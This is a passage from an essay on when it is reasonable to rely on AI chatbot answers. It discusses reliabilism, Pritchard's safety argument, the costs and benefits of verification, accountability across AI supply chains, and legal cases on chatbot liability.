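Durán and Jongsma consider whether doctors should instead demand an explanation of each result. If a program identifies a mole in a photograph as cancer, for example, a second program can show which features of the photograph led to that result. But the doctor then needs a reason to think the second program describes the first one correctly, and may not understand the second any better than the first. Such explanations can add to other evidence but can't replace it.

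Durán and Jongsma conclude that a reliable algorithm can justify a doctor in believing its result without justifying any particular treatment. They give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If the predicted risk is raised, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups may accept the prediction and put the baby's safety first, but they disagree about which risk is worse.

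The woman with the headache faces a similar gap. She is in a worse position than the doctors in these examples, who work with people able to assess the system and know when a result looks odd.

### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that reliabilists should consider how serious errors are as well as how often they occur. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of a face-recognition program that police use to identify suspects. The program has an excellent record but then identifies an innocent person as a suspect. One mistake hardly changes its success rate, but on Humphreys's view, a serious enough mistake is sufficient reason to stop judging the program reliable.

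Durán takes the objection seriously and gives a real example. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had failed while converting a number into a format too small to hold it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's different flight path.

A rare error can matter because of the harm it does. In the earlier painkiller example, a mistaken yes causes an average loss of 500 units, so a source that is right 99.9% of the time is worth following, with an average gain of about 0.5 units. If a mistaken yes causes a loss of 10,000 units, following the same source produces an average loss of about 9 units. A reliabilist can accept this without changing the theory, by saying that severity affects whether to act on an answer, not whether the answer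 is likely to be true.

Humphreys also thinks a serious enough error undermines the belief that a source knows what it is talking about. This is plausible for people. Suppose a competent pharmacist would call ibuprofen an antibiotic once in a million answers and an incompetent one would do so once in a thousand. A customer who was 99% sure the pharmacist was competent should be only about 9% sure after hearing this mistake once, even though one mistake barely changes the pharmacist's success rate.

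A strange error is weaker evidence against a language model than against a person, because a model can be excellent on most questions and still make a mistake that no professional would make. If the blunder is only ten times as common in bad models as in good ones, a customer who was 99% confident that the model was good should now be about 91% confident. How much one such error reveals about a model has to be measured, and intuitions formed on people may be a poor guide.

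In reply to Humphreys, Durán first separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error is a one-off event, such as an isolated fault in a calculation, and Durán regards it as bad luck that does not make the algorithm less reliable. To tell the two apart, one runs the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is very unlikely to be random.

Durán's test doesn't transfer easily to chatbots. They usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get both right and wrong answers without any malfunction. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one run out of twenty, a second run will probably be fine, and the test will not have shown that the error was systematic. But that 5% chance is part of the model's propensity, which is what a reliabilist cares about, and measuring it would take many more runs. The chance of seeing the error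 at least once is about 64% in 20 runs and 95% in 59.

For systematic errors, Durán recommends finding out which indicator failed. If a face-recognition program becomes unreliable because people start wearing masks, users need not abandon it, but they should suspend their reliance on it until the old conditions return or developers adapt the program. If people judged a program reliable on the wrong grounds, as Wu and Zhang did, they should replace those grounds and revise their judgement.

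The hardest errors come from things nobody thought to check. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán proposes that doctors and other experts scrutinise important outputs and overrule the system where necessary. Durán concedes that these conditions will probably not cover every serious error, but adds that no theory of knowledge can promise freedom from error, which is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty. But the remedy requires a knowledgeable person to look at the output, and a chatbot user at home usually has nobody to do that.

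### A system that keeps changing

Even a user who accepts reliabilism needs to know how reliable her chatbot is. Magnus argues that a single percentage would make no sense. Nobody can infer the reliability of Google's Gemini from a figure for ChatGPT. Companies also change their products between conversations. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people had ridiculed, it may have improved generally, or its developers may have patched only that answer. Accuracy also varies with the topic and how the user phrases the question.

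Magnus adds that a sensible way of checking a source can fail with AI. People often ask about something they already know and, if the answers are good, believe the source about things they don't know. This is reasonable with a human expert, because her knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the questioner's does. Magnus tried it on ChatGPT in 2023 with the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label from the philosophy of science that appears in only a handful of papers. Asked about the thesis directly, ChatGPT said it had no information. Asked first about the related and much-discussed topic of inductive risk, it could answer well, but it then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. The good first answer would have encouraged a user to believe the bad second one.

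The models Magnus tested are long out of date, so the example isn't evidence of how often current ones fail, but the argument about averages doesn't depend on the example. Suppose a chatbot is right 99% of the time on familiar topics, which make up nine-tenths of its questions, and 60% of the time on obscure ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 95%, which is too low for the familiar topics and too high for the obscure ones.

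The reliabilist can reply that the theory never required a single figure for reliability. A fever thermometer is reliable for fevers even though it is useless in an oven. Durán makes the same point about algorithms with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments. Only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched those of local doctors, although it had done better in the United States. The disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong, but the American results were a poor guide to how doctors elsewhere would receive it. A useful claim about a chatbot's reliability would therefore name the version, the kind of question and the conditions of use. Developers can keep a version fixed for long enough to test it, and Ferrario and colleagues count telling users about updates among the signs of a reliable process.

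This answers Magnus on whether chatbots can be reliable, but it leaves much of the problem of evidence unsolved. The woman with the headache would have to know which version she was using and whether her question resembled the ones in the tests. A question about two common tablets may look routine but be unusual because of a third medicine she forgot to mention. She would need some knowledge of pharmacology to tell the difference.

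### Reasons the user can give

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but think users get too little attention in it. People form beliefs by interpreting an output, so the process that needs to be reliable includes the person. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will be more careful.

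Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. A novice who believes them all is right 90% of the time. An experienced user rejects 8 of the 10 wrong answers and, out of caution, 10 of the right ones. She is left with 82 beliefs, 80 of them true, so she is right about 98% of the time with the same chatbot. A user's knowledge can make the output more useful, though misplaced confidence in her own judgement could make it less useful.

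Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the standard for calling a process reliable should rise with the moral stakes. In their example, someone remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. That memory seems good enough if missing the deposit would mean a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. The threshold for acting on an answer, described earlier, leads to the same practical advice without making reliability itself depend on the stakes.

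Most importantly, Schmidt and Blatt demand that responsible users have their own reasons for thinking the process reliable. A process reliabilist can object that this asks too much. The creationist's pupils learn biology without being able to defend their teacher's methods, and children can read thermometers. The objection is right about what people can know. But an adult deciding whether to rely on a chatbot for medical advice can judge its reliability only from the evidence she has. Schmidt and Blatt are asking how she should decide, while Goldman's theory explains how her belief could turn out to be justified.

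Most users can't assemble that evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent certifiers test systems against recognised standards and that ordinary users rely on their findings. Certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which describes the main components and design choices, the problems the developers expect, and what they have done about them. They would also have to examine how people use the system. The rescue robot's map, for instance, shows radiation only from solid objects. A police officer who didn't know this could walk into a contaminated laboratory, so the officer's training needs certifying as well as the sensor.

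A certificate is testimony, so anyone relying on it is again relying on a human adviser and has to judge whether the certifier is competent and honest. Schmidt and Blatt themselves say that confidence in certifiers depends on public scrutiny that can expose misconduct. The reputation condition applies to a certifier much as it did to the pharmacist, because the threat of losing a good reputation is weak if careless certificates seldom come to light. Still, certification requires far less than an accountable adviser behind every answer, since one careful examination can serve millions of users for as long as the company keeps offering the version examined.

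## The view that answers should be checked before use

A certificate describes how a model performs across many questions, so a user still can't tell from it whether a particular answer is wrong. Some philosophers conclude that nobody should believe an answer just because a model gave it, however good the model's record. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that these systems are usually right but argues that this isn't enough. Another argument for checking is practical and needs no theory of knowledge. It compares the effort of a check with the losses it prevents.

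### Pritchard's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is appropriate to rely on something only if it could not easily fail.
2. Something can succeed nearly all the time and still be able to fail easily.
3. Generative AI is like this. Most of its answers are true, but it could easily give false ones.
4. So it is not appropriate to rely on generative AI alone, and nobody gains knowledge by doing so.

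Pritchard calls an outcome safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. Someone who dangles from a penthouse for a thrill may come to no harm, but she could easily lose her grip and die. Someone watching television inside the apartment is safe from falling. The safety condition applies this idea to belief, so that a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, its main defenders are Timothy Williamson, Ernest Sosa and Pritchard.

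Pritchard uses an imaginary parachute to show that a high success rate doesn't guarantee safety. It opens 99% of the time, but a design flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump. Pritchard says that nobody should trust it, and that skydivers carry a reserve so that they couldn't easily end up without a working parachute. Similarly, someone who concludes from the long odds that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. She can know by reading the result in a respected newspaper, because such newspapers take great care over lottery results. Pritchard adds that you would be appalled if someone tore up your ticket because of the odds alone.

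The evidence for premise 3 is hallucination. A model may invent a source and then withdraw it as soon as the user objects. Pritchard takes this to show what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", meaning that the model imitates an expert's answer, and the imitation is usually true but sometimes wildly false. Similarly, a model that describes pictures can get one right and fail on another that looks identical to a person.

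Pritchard objects only to believing an answer solely because AI produced it, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. A user who looks for errors and finds independent support can still gain knowledge with a model's help.

### The jumper and the ticket holder

Suppose two parachutes each have a 1% chance of failing. One has Pritchard's design flaw. The other comes from a batch of 100 in which 99 are flawless and one has a severed cord, and nobody can tell which. A jumper is equally likely to die with either parachute, so she seems to have no reason to prefer one. If engineers reduced the flawed design's failure rate to one in a million, she should choose it over a parachute from the batch, even if it still came close to failing on every jump.

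The example is persuasive largely because 1% is a terrible failure rate for a parachute. Jumpers carry a reserve because two parachutes that each fail independently on 1% of jumps would both fail on only one jump in 10,000.

Near-failures matter as evidence. A parachute that barely opens on calm days will probably do worse in a strong wind, so its 99% record overstates how well it would work in those conditions. Similarly, if a chatbot's correct answer about a painkiller becomes wrong when the user rewords the question, its score on a test with fixed wording probably overstates its accuracy when users phrase questions differently. A user can allow for this by lowering their estimate of p, the chance that the answer is right.

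In the lottery example, the stakes give the ticket's owner good reason to check the newspaper before tearing up her ticket, whether or not she already "knew" it had lost. Suppose the ticket has one chance in 10 million of winning $10 million. Tearing it up unchecked loses $1 on average. If the newspaper would reveal a win 99.9% of the time, checking it first saves about 99.9 cents of that, which is a good return on a few seconds' reading. Once she reads that she lost, her chance of holding the winning ticket falls from one in 10 million to about one in 10 billion. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues more generally, against Pritchard, that thinking about what could easily have happened has no advantage here over thinking about probabilities.

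Safety also gives little guidance to someone who doesn't yet know the answer. *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) raises a similar problem for Pritchard's related theory of risk, which holds that an event is riskier the less the world would have to change for it to happen. If a chatbot's answer is wrong, nothing would have to change for it to be wrong. So a user can't conclude that the answer couldn't easily be wrong unless she has first concluded that it is right, which is what she wanted to find out. Pritchard replies that people can make reasonable estimates of risk from limited information. They can, but when someone has to decide whether to act, such an estimate seems to serve the same purpose as a probability.

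### Human experts and better models

Pritchard accepts that human experts make mistakes, but says theirs are of a different kind, because an expert who errs is usually trying to get things right and one who lies at least has a view about what is true. But safety concerns how easily an error could happen, so the cause of an error matters only if it makes the error more or less likely to happen. For example, a conscientious pharmacist at the end of a long shift could easily read the wrong line of a table.

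If that possibility makes all her answers unsafe, hardly anyone learns anything from experts. If it doesn't, because she would not easily get this common combination of drugs wrong, chatbot answers should be judged the same way. A model may often invent references to obscure papers but almost never misstate the capital of France. Similarly, we don't reject a newspaper's lottery results because its gossip column is unreliable. The fact that a model errs easily on some questions does not establish premise 3's claim that it could easily have erred on this one.

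A model's readiness to withdraw a false answer shows little about how it produced the answer, because models also defer to users who are mistaken.

A falling error rate alone would not satisfy Pritchard, since the belief about the lottery ticket fails his test even when the odds of error are one in 10 million. A model that declined to answer instead of guessing might satisfy him. Suppose a model has solid information on 90 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other ten, getting half of them right. If it answers everything, it is right 95% of the time, but any given answer might be a guess. If it declines the ten, its remaining answers are all right and could not easily have been wrong, though the user loses five correct guesses. If it declines only eight of the ten, two of its 92 answers are still guesses, and the user can't tell which. Pritchard leaves open the possibility that developers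 could make a future system safe enough to rely on.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that a machine-learning system deserves trust only if its users can know that its outputs are correct, and that knowing this takes more than an accurate system. The main example is a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of infected patients come from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. The model does very well in tests, partly because it has learned to tell the collections apart by details such as the space above a patient's shoulders. When researchers made images that combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' X-rays, a model of this kind did worse.

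A program can be highly accurate and still detect nothing. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that always outputs "no" is right 98% of the time.

A reliable system can also become unreliable when the setting changes. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. About 99% of its positive results would be right in a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, but only half would be right in a hospital with 100 of each. Vandenburgh holds that even a correct diagnosis in the second hospital isn't knowledge, because the patient could easily have had SARS. The case resembles Goldman's well-known example of a driver who happens to look at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes.

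A reliabilist can accept most of this, since Durán already defines reliability over an appropriate range of cases. The reliabilist can also use robustness tests to find out how far p will fall when conditions change.

Vandenburgh's standard is more lenient than Pritchard's use of the image errors suggests. People can mistake a mule painted with stripes for a zebra, but they can still recognise zebras at a zoo, where such tricks are rare. Doctored images therefore undermine a model only where somebody is likely to supply them. A model also doesn't have to ignore every irrelevant feature. For example, a program could decide whether x is 1 or 0 by testing whether x + 0.3xy is greater than 0.5. It uses an irrelevant number, y, but it is always right if both numbers can only be 0 or 1.

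### Sources with checks built in

One of Pritchard's own examples suggests that regular checks can make an unsafe source fit to rely on. A slapdash tax adviser does good work because his boss regularly audits it, so his clients can rely on him even though they can't trust him.

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) makes a similar case for scientific AI. Rathkopf thinks no amount of training will eliminate hallucination, because the data never determine everything a generative model could produce. But scientists can build a reliable workflow around a model that still hallucinates. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules, sometimes produces an orderly fold for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. To limit such errors, the system generates many candidate structures and ranks them, penalising, for instance, those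 in which atoms overlap too much. It also scores each part of the chosen structure for predicted accuracy. The developers tested both the ranking and the scores on data they had not used to train the model.

The weather program SEEDS limits the effect of errors by producing many forecasts, typically 512. One physically impossible forecast therefore hardly changes the estimated chance of rain, as long as such errors are neither common nor correlated. Rathkopf says that such methods work only where scientists already know enough about the subject to design them.

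If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a separate check catches 80% of its errors, wrong answers get through only 1% of the time instead of 5%. But a check that relies on the same mistaken webpage as the chatbot will miss the error.

### What a check is worth

A self-employed designer asks a chatbot how to treat an expense on her tax return. The answer is right with probability p, and acting on a wrong one costs her L. A check costs c, catches a share k of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If she relies on the answer unchecked, her average loss is (1 − p)L. If she checks, she pays c, and the errors that get past the check cost her (1 − p)(1 − k)L on average. Checking is therefore better when

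c < (1 − p) × k × L.

With p = 0.95, k = 0.8 and L = $2,000, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $80. It would be worth paying an accountant $60 to check the answer, but not $100.

This assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss. If correcting the error costs something, that cost should be subtracted from L. A check is also worth less if it rejects right answers. If the accountant wrongly rejected 2% of right answers, and each rejection cost the designer $500, the average cost would be 0.95 × 0.02 × $500 = $9.50, and the check would be worth at most $70.50.

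*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops a more general version for workplaces. In its model, the value of catching an error depends on whether the worker can then do the task correctly herself, and each extra bit of checking finds fewer errors than the last. The model also separates the worker's interests from her employer's. If she would bear only $200 of a $2,000 loss, the check in the example is worth $8 to her and $80 to the firm, so she may sensibly skip it when the firm would want it done.

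A better model can lead to more uncaught errors. If the chatbot improves from 95% to 97% accuracy, the designer's check is worth only $48, so she should stop paying $60 for it. She then acts on a wrong answer 3% of the time instead of 1%. She is still better off, because her average total cost falls from $80 to $60. But someone else harmed by the errors may be worse off, and Huang and colleagues find that better AI can reduce the value some workers provide to their employers.

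The formula compares checking an answer with relying on it unchecked, so it doesn't show that relying on a checked answer is wise. In the headache example, a mistaken yes does 500 times as much harm as the relief does good. With the 95% source and a check that catches 80% of errors, mistaken answers still pass 1% of the time, so the average harm is five times the benefit of the relief. The woman would do better not to take the tablet. Even if checking took no effort or money, the check would have to catch more than about 96% of errors before she should rely on an answer that passed.

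### Whether checking defeats the purpose

The usual objection to checking AI answers is that someone who has to check every one might as well do the work herself. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) makes this case about lawyers, who have a duty not to mislead the court. He argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more lawyers need to verify its output by hand, so its net value is often negligible. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj (2025) describes this as a hypothesis.

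*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (Slaw, 2025), a practitioner's reply, points out that lawyers already verify their juniors' memos and says that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page. A commenter on the reply notes that checking an invented case can take a long time because the lawyer is searching for something that doesn't exist. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how long checking takes.

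In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use a model to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes a correct brief in 34 minutes, saving 56 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes without checking it, which saves another 28 minutes but leaves the two errors for someone else to find.

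Lijo also gives figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. OpenAI announced that frontier models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The accompanying paper included the time an expert would need to review the output and redo any failures, and found that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Checking and repair used up most of the apparent saving. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones should need fewer repairs. But Lijo calculates that review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 had made no mistakes.

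Yuvaraj's objection is therefore correct for tasks where checking takes as long as doing the work. It is much weaker where an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm, as with a proof that a computer can check or a quotation on a page the user can open.

### Choosing which answers to check

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) holds that lawyers should verify AI output in proportion to the task and the tool. If checking is expensive, a lawyer can decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts she can verify, or pay for full verification. She can also verify what she can and accept some risk on the rest, although this may leave her liable. But she can't rely on the output without any verification or review.

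Stakes make a large difference. Imagine a firm that receives 10,000 AI answers, of which 500 would cost $2,000 each if wrong and the rest $20 each. Using the earlier accuracy figures and a check that costs $10, the firm gains as follows:

| Policy | Cost of checks | Average loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Check everything | $100,000 | $47,600 | −$52,400 |
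| Check the 500 high-stakes answers | $5,000 | $40,000 | $35,000 |

A firm that can run only a fixed number of checks should use them where they would reduce errors most. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) derives this rule for checks of equal cost, measuring the gain as the answer's chance of being wrong minus the checker's. If answers are wrong 5% of the time and the checker 2%, checking a hundred answers removes three errors on average. But on questions where the checker is wrong half the time, replacing those answers with the checker's verdicts would add errors.

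A quick check can help users decide when to run a stronger one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best policy is to accept answers that score high on the quick check, reject those that score low and run the stronger check on those in between. Suppose the score is the probability that the answer is right, accepting a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as having to run the stronger check, and rejecting a right answer is five times as bad. The best policy is then to accept answers that score above 99%, reject those below 20% and run the stronger check on the rest.

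Checking an answer may take only one more question to the model. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) found that, on tax problems, a model would calculate an answer from contradictory facts but report the contradiction when asked to check the same facts. Such a check can catch some errors, although it isn't independent verification.

Checking a sample of answers is mainly useful for estimating the error rate, p. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes how lawyers in e-discovery, the search for documents relevant to a lawsuit, check samples of AI output from different categories before deciding what to hand over. If 5% of 10,000 answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten of the 500 errors. Correcting those ten barely helps, but finding them gives the firm an estimate of p, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 9%. The firm can then use this to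 decide which other answers to check.

Manufacturers face the same choice. The quality expert W. E. Deming argued that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through, and otherwise inspect none. This is the formula above, assuming a perfect check. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) gives the example of a supplier with three defects per million parts. A batch of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects, and inspecting 260 of the parts raises this only to 99.7%.

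Showing that a model is reliable enough to leave unchecked takes a lot of checking. In one of Lijo's examples, finding an error takes five minutes on average, correcting it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below this threshold, a user would need to check about 352 drafts and find no errors.

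Stopping checks too soon can waste a lot of time. In the same example, with a model that makes errors often enough, someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses about 33.5 minutes per task on average, including losses from missed errors. Someone who believes it is ten times its true value loses only about seven. Lijo also tested AI reviewers on briefs containing nine figures. When told that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than when given the true rate, and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment used a model as the reviewer, so people might respond differently.

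Deming's rule also assumes a stable process. Papadakis, who examined the rule in manufacturing, stresses that a factory must monitor its process continuously and keep out any batches made while the process was out of control. In several of the cases, quality never became good enough to stop inspecting every part. A firm that has stopped checking routine answers from a chatbot should keep sampling them, because an update to the model can suddenly change its error rate.

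## The view that people and companies can answer for the machine

On the fourth view, relying on a machine is reasonable when a person or company will bear some of the losses from its wrong answers. The model can't lose anything, but the company that trained it, the business that put it on a website and the professional who signed the resulting work all can. A firm has a reason to keep checking samples of its chatbot's answers only if it will bear some of those losses.

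Holding people and companies liable could raise p, the chance that an answer is right, and lower L, the user's loss from a wrong one. In the painkiller example, an average loss of 500 units put the threshold for relying on a yes at about 99.8%. If the woman could count on compensation for four-fifths of the harm, her loss would fall to 100 units and the threshold to 100/101, or about 99%. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would still fall well short. Compensation would help the designer with the tax question much more, because her whole loss is financial. If somebody were certain to repay all of it, she could act on any answer.

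### Making answers traceable

No one can be held responsible for an answer if its origin can't be established. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind and Google Research start from the institutions that make human experts credible, such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. They propose counterparts for AI systems that look for information and pass it on with little supervision.

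Before deployment, a system would have to reach an agreed level of competence in each field, in tests supervised by experts. In use, it would supply an audit trail showing its sources, its tools and the conditions that would invalidate its conclusion. A cryptographic credential would identify its owner and version, and standard logs would record what each system had passed to the next. The public would help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law. Developers would log significant updates publicly and retract outputs that proved false.

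Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gets its facts from another company's drug-interaction service and wrongly tells a customer that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe. Each company can blame the other if there are no logs of what the service sent and what the chatbot told the customer. An investigator who had those logs might find that the service supplied the right warning and the chatbot left it out.

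Marchal and colleagues concede that these records show who produced a claim, not whether it is true. They also accept that a model's written reasoning may be a rationalisation after the fact, that tracking identities creates a risk of surveillance, and that the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out. The proposals are also limited because they mainly supply evidence for holding someone accountable. Marchal and colleagues call for redress, but their examples are corrections and public logs, so they don't settle who pays the customer.

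### One model behind many products

*The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) revises a 2021 framework that centred on the team building an application. That focus made sense when the team usually trained its own model on its own data. Many teams now build on a frontier model they didn't train, and its owner may revise it without a published schedule. A pharmacy chain that tested its chatbot in March could therefore be offering a different product in April, even if it hadn't changed its own code.

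Percy and d'Avila Garcez imagine a government agency that buys a system for spotting security threats in public communications. A model developer, a platform company and an integrator contribute to it. The agency gradually extends it to monitor the whole population, and some analysts find prompts that make the model infer people's political affiliations. An audit at any one organisation could miss this, because the integrator can't see inside the model and the developer may not know how the agency uses it. Percy and d'Avila Garcez would therefore give each organisation specified duties, enforced through contracts, certificates and independent tests. They would also monitor results across the whole chain and hold users responsible for misuse.

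The monitoring seems especially valuable. Suppose 200 pharmacies run chatbots on the same model, and an update makes it miss a drug interaction. If each pharmacy receives three complaints, it may put them down to chance, but anyone who collected all 600 would see the pattern.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez also warn against making the last person in the chain responsible for everything. They describe a therapist who supervises several AI conversations and must step in when the software raises an alert. Like the driver of a nearly self-driving car, she gradually stops paying attention, but she is still blamed when something goes wrong. A person can usefully answer for a machine only if she has the time, information and authority to overrule it.

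### A business held to its chatbot's word

Responsibility is easiest to assign when a business uses a chatbot to describe its own services. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its reply, passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within days, but the airline refused the reduction.

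Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this argument "remarkable" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't.

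Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The passenger was compensated, though 15 months after the flights. The award alone would be a weak deterrent. If a chatbot misled 100 passengers at C$650 each and two of them pursued their claims to the end, the airline would pay C$1,300 and keep C$63,700. The bad publicity probably cost Air Canada more than the award did.

Business Law Today points out that this wasn't a court decision. Moffatt also booked the first flight before ChatGPT existed, and Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked. The last two facts matter little to the reasoning, because Rivers thought the airline would have been just as responsible for an ordinary web page. It matters more that the airline was describing its own fares. A company that runs a general chatbot has no special authority on another firm's refunds or on blood thinners,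 so it is less obvious that it owes its users the same duty.

### Claims against the developer

Someone harmed by a general-purpose chatbot may have only its developer to claim against. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers software and treats the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the new rules start with products that enter the market or come into use later than 9 December 2026.

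The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

| Harm that follows a wrong answer | Compensable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, such as a bleed | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes, but not to the defective product itself |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
| A purely financial loss, such as a tax penalty | No |
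| A breach of privacy, or discrimination, by itself | No |

Financial losses that result from a covered harm count, so an injured person can claim lost wages. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, notes that the reform also removes the old €500 minimum and the ceiling on liability. None of this helps the designer, who would have to seek a remedy in contract or negligence law.

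If the woman with the headache bleeds, she has suffered a kind of harm the directive covers, but she faces another obstacle because the directive counts software as a product but not information. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

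The woman's lawyer could argue that a chatbot is different, because faulty software generated the advice, whereas the newspaper only carried its advice. The developer could reply that the words did the harm in both cases. Both arguments are plausible, and no court has yet ruled on them under the new directive. Even if the woman won this point, she would still have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one wrong answer might not be enough.

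An American judge made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case brought by the mother of a boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

Defamation law protects the person an answer is about. In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist a summary of a lawsuit that falsely said the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) a Georgia court ruled for the company. The judge found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and the journalist's own doubts. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the output had caused any damage for which he could recover. The journalist had checked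 the claim and never published it, which protected Walters's reputation but weakened his case because he had less harm to point to.

### Disclaimers and proof

In *Walters*, the warnings helped OpenAI because they made it look unreasonable to believe the output. Air Canada tried to rely on contract terms instead, and failed because it never showed them to the tribunal. The Air Canada decision therefore leaves open whether a well-drafted clause would have protected the airline.

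A disclaimer can give users honest information. If an airline warned that its chatbot got one refund question in ten wrong, customers could decide when to check. A notice that answers may contain mistakes gives them almost no information about p, but it may still help the company leave them with the loss. A cap on damages does this more directly. If the terms limit claims to a year's subscription of $240, the designer bears $1,760 of a $2,000 loss. The EU directive stops manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability to injured people by contract, but only for the harms it covers.

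A claimant must also prove what happened. Moffatt had a screenshot and a loss that was easy to calculate from the fares. The woman would have to show that the chatbot said yes, that she would not have taken the painkiller otherwise, and that it caused her bleed. Suppose 3 in 100 patients like her would have bled anyway and the painkiller adds another 5. It then caused 5 of every 8 bleeds, so it probably caused any given one. If 6 in 100 would have bled anyway, it caused only 5 of every 11. On these figures alone, none of those 11 patients could prove her case on the balance of probabilities, although the painkiller did just as much harm.

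The directive eases some of this. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules should help more with questions about how a model works than with medical statistics.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. If half of the users who suffer a loss realise that the answer caused it, 40% of those can prove it, and the terms allow half of the remaining claims, the developer pays for only a tenth of the losses. If each wrong answer costs a user $2,000, cutting wrong answers from 5% to 3% saves users an average of $40 per answer but saves the developer only $4. The developer would therefore turn down an improvement that cost it $10 per answer.

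### What insurance could add

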